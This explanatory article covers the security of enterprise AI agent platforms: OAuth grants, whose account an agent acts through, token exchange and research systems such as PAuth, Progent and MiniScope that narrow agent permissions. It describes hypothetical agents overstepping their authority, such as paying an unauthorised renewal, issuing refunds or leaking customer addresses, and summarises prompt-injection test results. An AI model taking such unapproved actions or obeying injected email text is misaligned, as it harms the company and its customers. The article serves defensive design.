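# Security of enterprise AI agent platforms: permissions, connected apps and impersonation

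## What is an enterprise AI agent, and how does it get into company systems?

An enterprise AI agent is software that does office work inside a company's own systems, using a language model to choose the steps. A person gives it a task, and the agent reads mail, opens files, queries databases or changes records with some independence. Companies usually build these agents on an agent platform, a product for building, sharing and running them, such as ChatGPT workspace agents, Microsoft Copilot Studio or ServiceNow Now Assist. An agent can't work in a company's systems until someone grants it access, so its security depends a good deal on what access people grant and who else can use that access.

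A hypothetical company sells bicycle parts online. Customers write to its support mailbox, mostly to ask where their parcels are. Ruth, who runs the support desk, builds an agent for the easy cases. The agent reads each incoming message, looks up the order in the company's order system, then writes and sends a reply. If it can't find the order, it leaves the message for a person.

The support agent has five parts. The model takes in text and produces text. It can't open anything on its own and can only output a request, such as one to look up order 4417. The harness is the software that runs the model and its tools. *Agent security in the enterprise* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the layer connecting the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. Here the harness gives the model Ruth's instructions and the customer's email, carries out the lookup the model requests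 and returns the result, repeating this process until the reply has been sent. OpenAI cautions that a harness doesn't by itself isolate the agent from the surrounding machine and network. The connected apps are the outside applications the agent may read or change, here the mailbox and the order system. The trigger is the event that starts a run, here the arrival of a message. The stored credentials let the agent into the mailbox even when nobody is at work. OpenAI advises companies to keep long-lived credentials out of the model's context window, which is the text available to the model as it works.

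Developers used to write separate software for every application they wanted to connect. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* proposed replacing these one-off integrations with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common, open-source standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. An MCP server is a program that offers an application's data and functions in a form that any MCP-capable agent can use. Permission is usually handled separately through OAuth, a standard that lets a person or an administrator give one application access to another without sharing a password.

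### What the platforms offer in late 2026

OpenAI launched workspace agents in April 2026 as a research preview and has since made them generally available to business, enterprise and education customers. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) lists several that the company's own staff have built. One researches sales leads, drafts follow-up emails and updates the customer database. Another prepares parts of the month-end accounts. The agents run in the cloud and keep working when their users are away. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* explains how a builder (the person who creates and configures an agent) can start one on a schedule, from another program, or from the workplace chat service Slack, where it can respond to every message in a channel. By default, the agent asks for approval before it changes anything in a connected app,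 but the builder can turn off this requirement for some apps. The builder of a customer support agent may be tempted to do so, because having staff approve every reply removes most of the saving.

Microsoft's main product for building agents is Copilot Studio. In November 2024, Microsoft began a public preview of agents that work in the background and respond to events as well as conversation (*What's new in Copilot Studio*, 2024). A year later, Microsoft (2025) said these agents could reach more than 1,400 systems. A Microsoft notice reposted by the IT firm Itelio gives 30 July 2026 as the preview date for a feature that lets builders share event-triggered agents with colleagues. A shared agent runs in the background with each colleague's credentials. On 1 May 2026, Microsoft made Agent 365 generally available (Microsoft, 2026). Administrators can use it to observe, govern and secure agents,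 including those of partner companies, and Microsoft gave "agent sprawl" as a reason for buying it.

Anthropic calls the apps connected to Claude, its AI assistant, connectors. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 950 MCP servers in Claude's connector directory. An administrator can authorise a connector once for the whole organisation. Employees inherit access through the groups they already belong to, and the connection is in place when they first log in. Anthropic is also previewing a way to reach MCP servers inside a company's private network. ServiceNow, Salesforce and Google also sell agent platforms, and each has an advantage because many customers already keep their tickets, sales records or mail in its software.

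### How a grant of access works

OAuth lets Ruth connect the support mailbox to the platform without giving it her password. The platform gets a token instead, a digital credential with limits on what it permits and for how long. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with sharing a password. The outside application has to store it, typically in readable form, and gets access to everything the password opens, with no time limit. Ruth can't shut out one application without changing the password, which shuts out every other application that uses it. A break-in at any of them exposes the password and everything it protects.

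Hardt's scheme has four parties. The resource owner is whoever can grant the access, here Ruth. The client is the agent platform ("client" here means an application, not a customer). The resource server is the mail service that holds the messages. The authorization server is the sign-in service that issues tokens. The same company often runs both servers.

1. Ruth clicks a button to connect the mailbox. The platform sends her browser to the sign-in service with a request that lists the scopes it wants. A scope is a category of action, such as reading all of a user's mail or sending mail in that user's name.
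2. Ruth signs in, and a consent screen shows her which application is asking and for what. She agrees or refuses. Google advises developers to ask for each scope only at the moment of need, for example when the user presses "Add to Calendar". An agent that works unattended can hardly follow this advice, because nobody will be there later to press anything.
3. The sign-in service sends Ruth's browser back to the platform with a short code. The platform presents the code, together with proof of its own identity, and receives an access token and usually a refresh token as well. Ruth's password has gone to the sign-in service and nowhere else.
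4. The harness makes an API call, a request from one program to another, asking the mail service for new messages. It attaches the access token. The mail service checks that the token is valid and covers the request, and returns the messages.
5. After a limited time the access token expires. The platform sends the refresh token to the sign-in service and gets a new access token. Ruth sees none of this.
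6. The grant ends when somebody revokes it. Ruth or an administrator can do so, and so can the platform, by notifying the sign-in service that it no longer needs the token.

Two common defences apply at the second step. Single sign-on lets an employee open the company's applications by signing in once with a company account. Multi-factor authentication requires further proof of identity besides the password, such as a code on a phone. Both protect Ruth's sign-in, but later calls carry only the token. This is usually a bearer token, which anyone who has it can use (Jones and Hardt, 2012), so a thief who copies it from the platform needs neither Ruth's password nor her phone. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) recommends tying tokens to a secret that only the rightful application holds.

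Ruth could also have used a service account instead of her own. A service account belongs to an application rather than a person. The software proves its identity with a cryptographic key, and no consent screen appears. Among other things, this choice affects whose name appears in the audit log, the record of who did what in a system. Security staff use that log for alerts and investigations.

### Why the grant outlasts the memory of it

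Suppose Ruth moves to another department and forgets about the agent. According to Microsoft's *Refresh tokens*, a refresh token in the company's system lasts 90 days by default in most cases, but each use replaces it with a new one. An agent that handles mail every day therefore never comes near the limit. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues recommend that a refresh token expire when the application has not used it for some time. This is sensible for an app that someone installed and abandoned, but it doesn't stop a forgotten agent that is still active.

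Whether changing a password cuts off the applications connected to an account depends on the provider. Microsoft distinguishes applications that can keep a secret of their own on a server, as a hosted agent platform normally can, from those that can't. If an application can, its refresh token survives when the user's password expires, when the user changes it, and when the user signs out everywhere. An administrator's password reset revokes the token if it is done from two of Microsoft's management consoles, but not from a third. Explicitly revoking the user's tokens does cancel it. Google is stricter about mail. Its *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains that a new password cancels both access and refresh tokens for applications that read a user's mail, except those built on its Apps Script service. So if Ruth changed her password, the support agent could lose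 access to a Google account but keep access to a Microsoft one. The best-practice document permits either behaviour. Microsoft's has some merit, since a company would not want its customer service to stop whenever an employee picked a new password.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out a standard way to cancel tokens, partly to prevent the abuse of abandoned tokens and of valid grants that the user does not know about. But the application has to start the procedure, typically because a user has logged out or uninstalled it, and nobody who has forgotten an agent will think to do either. Revocation may also take effect late. Some services check only the contents of an access token, without contacting the sign-in service, so they accept it until it expires even if the refresh token has been revoked. Gmail access tokens usually last an hour, so the delay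 there is short. Switching off the agent is separate from revoking its access, and OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave a token valid if another service already has it.

### How an agent differs from an employee and from fixed software

Companies have long given both people and programs access to their systems, and they manage the risks of each differently. OpenAI compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent would handle the same problem in an invoice workflow. The company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and invoicing will stop without it. An employee recognises that renewing means a new contract and refers the decision to someone more senior. Conventional software stops because renewal falls outside its rules. An agent may infer that renewal helps with the task and try to pay. The payment could pass every technical check, because the vendor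 is approved and the sum is within the limit, even though nobody has authorised the new contract.

The same could happen at the bicycle company if the agent's token for the order system permits changes to orders, including refunds. A customer writes in, angry about a late parcel, and demands a refund. A new member of Ruth's staff would probably ask before paying, and the automatic reply that the company used before could not issue refunds. The agent has the access, a plausible reason to use it, and instructions from Ruth that may not mention refunds. It can repeat the mistake across a whole morning's mail before anyone looks. OpenAI's invoice case is an illustration, not a real incident, so it doesn't show how often agents overstep. It does show that a valid credential is weaker evidence of permission when an agent holds it, because the company relies on an employee's judgement to cover what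 the access rules leave out, and on fixed software having no other path to take.

### The confused deputy

The support agent uses access granted by the company to handle requests from strangers. This can make it a "confused deputy", Norm Hardy's term in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) for a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on that person's behalf.

Hardy told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given the compiler, the program that translates users' code for the machine, permission to write to files in a system directory so that it could record statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating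 system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy could not blame any one line of code. The part of the compiler that wrote the output was correct when it was written and became wrong when staff added the licence. He thought the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Checking for forbidden file names would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there were legitimate. Tymshare added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it, so users who want output in a certain place have to supply a permission they hold.

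The support agent can easily become such a deputy. Suppose a stranger emails to ask for the delivery address on order 4418, which belongs to someone else. The stranger can't open the order system, but the agent can open every order in it. If the only check is the model's own judgement, the agent may well send the address, even though nobody has stolen a token or broken into anything. The agent is in one respect more vulnerable than the compiler, which received a file name in a field meant for file names. An email is free text, and the model may take part of it as an instruction (prompt injection).

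Cloudflare's *Securing MCP server* also applies the term to MCP servers that send users to another company's OAuth sign-in, where an attacker could exploit consent that the system has saved. Cloudflare tells developers to show their own consent screen first. Following Hardy's reasoning, the support agent could run each lookup with the customer's authority instead of the company's. The harness would verify who sent the message and pass that identity to the order system, which would return only that customer's orders, regardless of the model's request.

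## Whose access does an agent use when it acts?

An agent can act through the account of the person running it, the account of the person who built it, or an account of its own that all its users share. The builder usually picks one for each connected app. The choice determines what a user can access through the agent and whose name appears in the audit log. It also affects what happens to the agent's access when somebody leaves the company.

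Suppose Ruth builds a second agent for the bicycle company to answer her colleagues' questions from the company's file store. Owen, who has just joined the support desk, can read 600 files. Ruth can read 4,000, including supplier contracts, her notes on staff performance and 500 of the files Owen can read. Ruth could also ask the IT department for a separate account that can read only 300 files of manuals and delivery policies, 250 of which Owen can read.

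| Account the agent uses | Files Owen can reach through the agent | Files new to him | His total, with or without the agent | Name in the file store's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen's | 600 | 0 | 600 | Owen |
| Ruth's | 4,000 | 3,500 | 4,100 | Ruth |
| The agent's own | 300 | 50 | 650 | The agent's account |

When the agent uses Ruth's account, Owen can reach 600 + 4,000 − 500 = 4,100 files. That includes 3,500 he couldn't open before and 100 that he can open himself but the agent can't. Nobody has changed his permissions, so a manager who looked him up in the file store would still find 600. The 4,100 and 3,500 are upper limits, because Ruth may have told the agent not to discuss staff performance. But the file store will still return her notes if the agent requests them, so keeping them from Owen depends on the model following her instruction.

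### The user's account

Under the first arrangement, each person signs in to the file store when the agent needs it, and the agent works with that person's token. Owen gets what he could have found by searching himself. Microsoft says a Copilot Studio agent running this way can't do anything its user lacks permission to do. When Owen leaves the company, it closes his account as it would for anyone else. The agent should then lose its access to his files, but his colleagues can keep using the agent.

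The log is less satisfactory because systems often record an agent's call exactly as if the user had made it, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards. In such a system, if Owen's agent misunderstands a request and overwrites a price list, the file store's log will name Owen. An investigator can't tell from that record whether Owen or the agent made the change, so Owen can't use it to clear himself.

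### The builder's account

Shamir (2026) points out in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* that an agent does not necessarily act as the identity that invokes it. If Owen invokes an agent that acts as Ruth, the agent has Ruth's permissions, not his. Shamir works for SpecterOps, which sells software for finding attack paths, but Microsoft describes its own product in much the same way. In February 2026, Microsoft included running an agent on its builder's credentials in a list of ten common setup mistakes, because every user then inherits the builder's permissions.

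Some builders make this worse by letting people use an agent without signing in. If Ruth allowed this, a stranger with the link could gain access to 4,000 files. Shamir points out that a co-author may also be able to change an agent's instructions while it continues to run on someone else's credentials. If Ruth invited a colleague to help maintain her agent, he could then have it summarise supplier contracts that he has no right to open. Editors on OpenAI's platform can rewrite an agent's instructions and publish a new version, although only the owner can add or update apps while the agent is active in Slack. If the agent were connected to Ruth's mailbox instead of the file store, users might be able to send messages in her name.

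The file store's log would show Ruth reading every file that anyone asked the agent to read, even while she was on holiday. Files she read herself would appear under the same name.

When an agent's builder leaves the company, closing her account may stop the agent working for everyone, but keeping it open so the agent can run leaves a former employee's access live. Microsoft calls agents "orphaned agents" when their owners have left or have disabled accounts, and warns that they might continue to run and reach data with nobody responsible for them. An agent that people have stopped using is also a risk, because anyone with access can still call it and trigger actions under the builder's credentials.

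On OpenAI's platform, an agent still depends on its owner in some ways. For some apps, collaborators may be able to attach only accounts that belong to the owner, and editors can't transfer ownership. It would therefore be wise for Ruth to transfer ownership of the agent before her last day. More generally, South advises against tying an agent's management to one person's workflow.

### An account for the agent

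For each app, OpenAI lets builders choose between an "end-user account" and an "agent-owned account". With an end-user account, everyone who runs the agent signs in. With an agent-owned account, the agent uses a shared connection, and nobody needs to sign in during the run.

The agent-owned label can mislead, because a builder can set up such a connection with a personal account, and the agent then runs on the builder's access. OpenAI recommends using a service account where possible, and advises against a personal account unless the builder understands the risks. It warns administrators that anyone who can use such an agent may be able to read data or take actions "as the creator". Publishing agents with these connections requires a separate permission, so an administrator can let most staff publish agents but allow only a few to share credentials.

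In the example, a real service account limits Owen's gain to 50 files, but only if somebody chose the 300 files carefully. If the IT department gave the account access to the whole file store, perhaps to avoid later requests, the company would be worse off than if the agent used Ruth's credentials.

The file store's log shows that the agent's account read a file, but not who asked for it. If several agents use one account, the log doesn't identify the agent either. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) lists shared accounts among the reasons that companies can't establish whether a human, a system or an agent acted.

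The platform's own records may help. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists the start of each run, each call to a connected app and the OAuth credential lookup among the events in the platform's compliance logs. An investigator could try to match these events with the file store's entries, but security staff who watched only the file store would still not see Owen's name.

A service account stays active when an employee leaves, so the agent keeps working after Ruth has gone, but somebody has to take over responsibility for it. When Owen leaves, the company has to remove him from the agent's users, because anyone who may run the agent can in effect read its 300 files. Closing his account in the file store isn't enough, since the agent's connection never used that account. OpenAI lets owners share an agent with a group. People who leave the group lose the access it gave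 them, but keep any access they have through another group or a personal invitation.

Shared credentials appear to be common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, fixed secrets that software presents to gain access. The figures do not measure how often a shared key gives access to more than the users could reach themselves, which is what matters most in Owen's case.

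### Acting on behalf of a user

When the agent uses Owen's account, it is limited to his permissions, but the log doesn't show that an agent acted. Giving the agent its own account makes its actions visible in the log but no longer limits it to what Owen is allowed to do. Token exchange, an OAuth procedure, can produce a single token that identifies both Owen and the agent.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish impersonation from delegation. If a program impersonates Owen, it gets some or all of his rights, and the service receiving the token can't tell the program from him. If Owen delegates to the program, it keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for him. Impersonation in this sense needn't involve deceit, and Owen may have agreed to it.

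For the file agent, an exchange with delegation would go as follows.

1. Owen signs in and asks his question. The platform holds a token that represents Owen (the subject token) and one that represents the agent (the actor token). The agent needs an identity of its own for this, which products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID supply.
2. The platform sends both tokens to the company's sign-in service, along with the name of the file store and the scope it wants.
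3. The sign-in service validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Owen. Owen's token can contain a "may_act" field that names the agent as eligible.
4. The sign-in service issues a new token that names both of them, and the platform presents it to the file store.

Leaving out the expiry time and some other fields, the new token might contain this:

```json
{
  "aud": "file-store",
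  "scope": "files.read",
  "sub": "owen",
  "act": { "sub": "file-agent" }
}
```

The "aud" field (for "audience") identifies the service that should accept the token. The "sub" field (for "subject") identifies the person whose rights are being used, and the "act" field (for "actor") identifies the agent using them. Because the token identifies both, the file store can record that the file agent opened a document for Owen.

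The platform could have skipped the exchange and simply replayed a token that Owen had obtained for the file store:

```json
{
  "aud": "file-store",
  "scope": "files.read",
  "sub": "owen"
}
```

The file store would then treat the request as Owen's. Otsuka and colleagues argue that developers who use unmodified OAuth for agents either replay the user's token in this way or rely on overly broad API keys. Some tokens also carry an identifier for the application that requested them. South considers this identifier too uninformative to serve as an agent's identity. In this case, it might identify the platform but not which of its many agents made the call.

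Services can use the second name to limit what the agent does, as well as to log it. The Coalition for Secure AI separates an agent's own rights from those it uses on someone else's behalf, and recommends that services enforce both. In its example, an invoice agent may make a payment only when it is acting for an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is no more than 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and the risk score is low enough. A payment system that received only the analyst's name couldn't apply a special limit to the agent. If the file store took the same approach, Owen could use the agent to reach only the 250 files that both he and the agent's account may open. That is fewer than under any of the three arrangements in the table, and the agent wouldn't give him access to any file he couldn't already open.

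This depends on every service along the way supporting it. Jones and colleagues leave it to the sign-in service whether to issue a token with two names, and a request that includes only Owen's token can't produce delegation. The file store also has to read the "act" field and write it to its log. McGuinness (2026) finds in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. A company that buys its agent platform from one vendor and its file store from another can't assume that both will represent the agent in the same way.

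When agents pass work to other agents, a token can record the chain of actors by nesting one "act" field inside another. Under the standard, services deciding on access are to consider only the current actor in the chain, and the earlier ones are included for information. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that would let every service trace such a chain back to the person who started it.

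Cancelling Owen's original token also does not necessarily cancel the new one, because Jones and colleagues treat the exchange as a one-time event that does not tightly link the two tokens. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that delegation tokens last only seconds or minutes, which would limit the damage.

### Scheduled work and shared channels

Requiring every user to sign in would protect Ruth's files, but it would also prevent agents from doing some of the work companies buy them for. OpenAI's agents work in Slack only if all their app connections are shared because, according to its security overview, Slack can't pause a run to authenticate each person who calls on the agent. Scheduled runs have a similar problem, since nobody may be available to sign in when they start. For builders who use a personal account in Slack anyway, OpenAI suggests limiting the agent to a trusted channel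 of company employees and restricting what the connection can do.

In Copilot Studio, an event trigger can use only the builder's credentials, according to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*. For the agent to run unattended, every action that requires authentication must use them too. Microsoft reminds builders of this before they publish, and notes that users might be able to use those credentials to access data or start actions.

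Copilot Studio runs ordinary tools under the user's account by default. Microsoft's February 2026 list is not quite consistent about this, as it also describes the builder's account as the default for certain tools. If a builder switches to their own credentials, an automatic scan produces a warning. The builder still makes the decision, and may have good reasons for wanting an agent that never asks colleagues to sign in.

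Microsoft has therefore given administrators a way to block builder credentials. The public preview began in September 2025, and a notice that Itelio reposted gave 25 August 2026 as the date of general availability. The block is off by default, and administrators can turn it on for an environment (a separately governed area for apps and data) or a group of environments. It covers new and existing agents and the automated workflows they call. Users then see sign-in prompts where agents previously used the builder's credentials without prompting them.

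When the block is on, agents that start on a schedule or in response to an event fail because no user is present to supply credentials. This is a serious drawback for a company that relies on them, and it probably explains why Microsoft left the block off by default. Microsoft suggests turning it on in sensitive or production environments where builders share agents with other people. The bicycle company could follow this advice by putting Ruth's file agent in an environment with the block on. An overnight stock report could run in a separate environment with the block off, few users and a service account with narrow permissions.

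The conflict may be easing. Dynamics Communities' *Power Platform 2026 Release Wave 1* lists an update that lets builders configure triggers with the end user's credentials, so that the agent runs as that user and would no longer need its builder's access. But for the agent to work unattended, the user would presumably have to leave a standing grant in place, and could forget it as easily as Ruth could forget hers.

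An agent can also ask the absent user for approval. South describes an OpenID standard for this, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, in which the agent sends a request, the user receives a prompt on a phone, and the agent can do other work while it waits. This seems well suited to an occasional sensitive step, such as a refund above a certain amount. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that it can keep up with agents acting at full speed. People who receive too many prompts also tend to approve them without reading them.

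Shared connections are also reasonable for some team work. If everyone in a warehouse channel is already allowed to see the delivery records, an agent that posts a daily summary through a service account reveals nothing new, and making each person sign in would add little protection. The danger arises when the account can open records that people reading the output aren't allowed to see.

Per-user sign-in doesn't close that gap when an agent answers a group. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent can read the salary data the officer can, and may reveal it to colleagues who lack that access. Similarly, if Ruth ran the file agent under her own account in a channel she shared with Owen, its answers could draw on any of her 4,000 files, though Owen can open only 500 of them. A token issued on Ruth's behalf wouldn't prevent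 this, because it would name her as the subject and leave out the other people in the channel. South found no standard method for restricting an agent to the permissions that all members of a channel share. Companies can write their own finer access rules, but these are complex to implement.

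## Why are an agent's permissions wider than its task, and can they be narrowed?

When Ruth connected the support mailbox, she had to choose whether to let the agent send mail. She wanted it only to send each customer one reply about their parcel, but OAuth scopes aren't normally that narrow. The scope she granted lets the agent send any message to any address for as long as the grant lasts.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes operators from operations. An operator is a kind of action, such as transferring money, and an operation is that action with its parameters filled in, such as transferring $100 to Bob. A scope permits the operator, so a bank that receives a valid token can't tell whether the account holder wanted to send $100 to Bob or $5,000 to somebody else.

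Vendors can avoid part of the excess by requesting less access. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the access that ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested with the least that their functions needed, and found six connectors that requested too much. The scopes for ChatGPT's Gmail connector gave it access to 50 of Gmail's functions when 32 would have been enough. The interface advertised only the ability to read mail, but the scopes also let the connector change and delete it. OpenAI and Anthropic may have narrowed these requests since.

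Even a careful administrator can't always choose the smallest grant, because some tasks have no single smallest one. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For 30% to 33% of the tasks built from Microsoft's table, at least two grants were sufficient, neither contained the other, and neither could be narrowed and still be sufficient. The figure for Google was 3.2%. For example, an application that needs to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, can request either a BigQuery scope covering 286 functions, some of which write data, or a read-only scope covering 565 functions across 27 services. The safer choice depends on whether the company worries more about altered data or exposed data. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the percentages don't measure how often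 real agents run into the problem.

Finer scopes, such as permission for bank transfers of up to $500, would help up to a point. But Sharma and colleagues argue that there are too many combinations of recipient, amount and date to define a scope for each, and that some values don't exist until the task is under way. For example, a bank can't write a scope in advance for "a quarter of my Citi balance".

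Limiting permissions by purpose is even harder. A scope that named the approved vendor and the permitted sum would still have let OpenAI's invoice agent renew the document-signing subscription. OpenAI's concern is whether renewal was part of the task, and it recommends sending new commitments to an independent approver.

### Measuring an agent's reach

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing agents. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm that is still possible with security controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

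Suppose the bicycle company's order system holds the names and addresses of 20,000 customers, the support agent's token allows refunds, and Ruth has turned off approval for replies. The reachable surface includes the whole mailbox, all 20,000 records, refunds on any order and every email address in the world. Without other controls, the effective blast radius is about as large. The agent could email the customer list to a stranger before anyone had to make a decision, so the maximum completed effect is at least the disclosure of every customer's name and address.

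The IT department could replace the token with one that only reads orders, and have the mail server reject any message from the agent to someone who hasn't emailed first. The agent could then no longer issue refunds, and fewer people could receive a leak. But an attacker could email first, and the agent could still send them all 20,000 addresses.

If staff approved every reply, the agent could do no more by email on its own than write a draft. OpenAI discusses a similar agent, which summarises customer cases and drafts responses, and warns that approving the sending step doesn't undo the reading of sensitive records or block other ways for data to leave. Limiting each lookup to the orders of the customer who wrote in would do more. The agent could then reveal a customer's order details only to that customer, although it could still read other customers' messages in the mailbox.

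### How two reasonable permissions make a leak

Being able to read orders doesn't by itself disclose anything to outsiders, and a mail account with nothing private in it can't leak much, so Ruth could sensibly approve each permission on its own. Together, they let the agent send private records outside the company, which is why OpenAI advises companies to review capabilities together as well as individually. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) similarly points out that permission to open a document need not include permission to transmit it.

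In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes a system in which the agent's role sets an upper limit on its permissions, a classifier takes account of the current task, and company policy prohibits dangerous combinations of permissions. Prohibiting combinations would suit Ruth's file agent, which answers colleagues and doesn't need to email outsiders, but not the support agent, which has to put order details into outgoing email. The company would instead need a rule connecting the support agent's permissions to read orders and send email, so that it can email an order's details only to the person who placed the order.

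Splitting permissions between agents doesn't solve the problem if the agent that reads orders can pass those orders to the agent that sends mail. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore examines how the permissions of several agents combine across a company. The analysis is done at the design stage and identifies arrangements that may need approval steps or a redesign.

### PAuth: permission for one task

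Sharma and colleagues built PAuth, a system that treats the user's request as the permission. In their main example, a user asks an agent to check a Citi credit card balance and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase account.

1. The user signs the text of the request, and the software sends it to both banks. The agent can't alter the text without invalidating the signature.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program serves only as a description and never runs. The model has no access to outside content, so instructions hidden in a web page can't reach it.
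3. Ordinary software extracts the part of the program that determines each call the bank should expect. Sharma and colleagues call this a slice.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which contains the value and a record of how Citi produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000, divides it by four and compares the answer with the requested amount. It also checks the recipient.

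Chase's slice, in simplified form, is:

```
let bal = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", bal / 4)
```

If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user about that payment. The agent keeps no permissions after the task ends.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, workplace chat, office work, travel and shopping, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, a set of tests for prompt injection. They also wrote 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using a function the task didn't need, or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without further questions to the user. The other 29 left a detail unspecified, such as which "necessary channels" to add a new colleague to. All 100 ran without further questions once the researchers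 rewrote the tasks to make every detail explicit. Translating a request cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task for each server, depending on the model.

"Stopped" means that the server prompted the user for approval, so a user who approves everything would undo the protection. The researchers assume that the user reads each request carefully before signing it. The score of 71 is probably a better guide to ordinary use than the perfect 100, since people seldom write instructions as complete as the revised ones.

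*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects that requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request could produce a broader slice than the user intended. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, which the agent could reduce by restating the task for the user to confirm. They are right that OAuth grants too much even when a request is clear, but a company using PAuth would have to deal with both problems.

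PAuth also requires each service to run a language model and see the full text of the request, including parts that concern other companies. A company could instead put a trusted proxy in front of an unchanged service. The proxy would hold the OAuth tokens and do the checks, but security would then depend on the proxy.

PAuth seems better suited to payments than to correspondence. When a language model has to compose a value, PAuth uses a placeholder that no actual value can match, so the call goes to the user for approval. The support agent's model composes the text of every reply, so PAuth, as described, would apparently send each one to Ruth, who turned off approval to save time.

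### Looser limits that ask less of the services

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places the check between the agent and its tools, so the services needn't change. Its rules name the functions an agent may call and can restrict their parameters, for example by allowing messages to one recipient only. A language model drafts the rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. A solver, which is a conventional program, then determines whether the revised rules allow anything that the current ones don't. Revisions that do so need approval, and the rest take effect at once. The model therefore can't grant a new permission, even if a hostile email tricks it into proposing one.

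On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another set of tests, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both cases, every expansion was approved automatically, to represent a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded.

MiniScope, the system that Zhu, Tseng and colleagues built, uses the scopes that services already offer. It finds the set of scopes that covers the agent's plan while opening the fewest functions, and asks the user for any that are missing. The user can allow a scope once, for the session or permanently. MiniScope also keeps the real credentials away from the agent, and it added only 1% to 6% to running time. However, it can't distinguish between two calls that need the same scope. Zhu and colleagues chose this coarser limit because they expected people to tire of approving individual recipients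 and files.

Going by their designs, the three systems would handle the support agent roughly as follows.

| What the agent tries to do | MiniScope | Progent | PAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete messages from the mailbox | Stops it, unless a granted scope covers deletion | Stops it, unless a rule allows deletion | Asks the user |
| Send a reply to the wrong person | Allows it | Stops it, if a rule fixes the recipient | Asks the user |
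| Put another customer's address in a reply to the right person | Allows it | Allows it, if the rules leave the text open | Asks the user |
| Send a correct reply | Allows it | Allows it | Asks the user |

Permissions can also go out of date. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) notes that systems such as Progent and MiniScope may permit a call after the evidence for it has become outdated. For example, the support agent might refund a customer for a missing parcel that had been found an hour earlier.

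An agent's permissions can also become wider than its task when it acquires something new partway through. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, imagine an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The computer arrives with an administrator's credential. As with the invoice agent, every check on the transaction still passes, because the payment, order and delivery are all valid.

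Their design quarantines whatever the agent acquires, works out its actual powers from the provider's records, and releases it only if those powers fit the task's limits. In the main test, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The researchers prepared these sequences themselves, and the design's guarantees depend on every acquisition passing through the control system and on the provider's records being authentic.

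### Can anyone know in advance what a task needs?

Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user grants it authority. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent learns only after opening the email that it must summarise recent messages and post the summary to Slack. Permissions based on the original request would block this work, but permissions broad enough for any list Alice might send would allow almost anything. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) consider it infeasible to list every operation an agent may perform. They would instead limit the resources it can reach, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets.

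For Alice's email, Progent starts by permitting a single search and requests more permissions once the agent has read the list. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of rule changes were expansions that needed approval. This is encouraging, but because the figure is a share of rule changes, it doesn't show how often a person would be asked for approval during a day's work.

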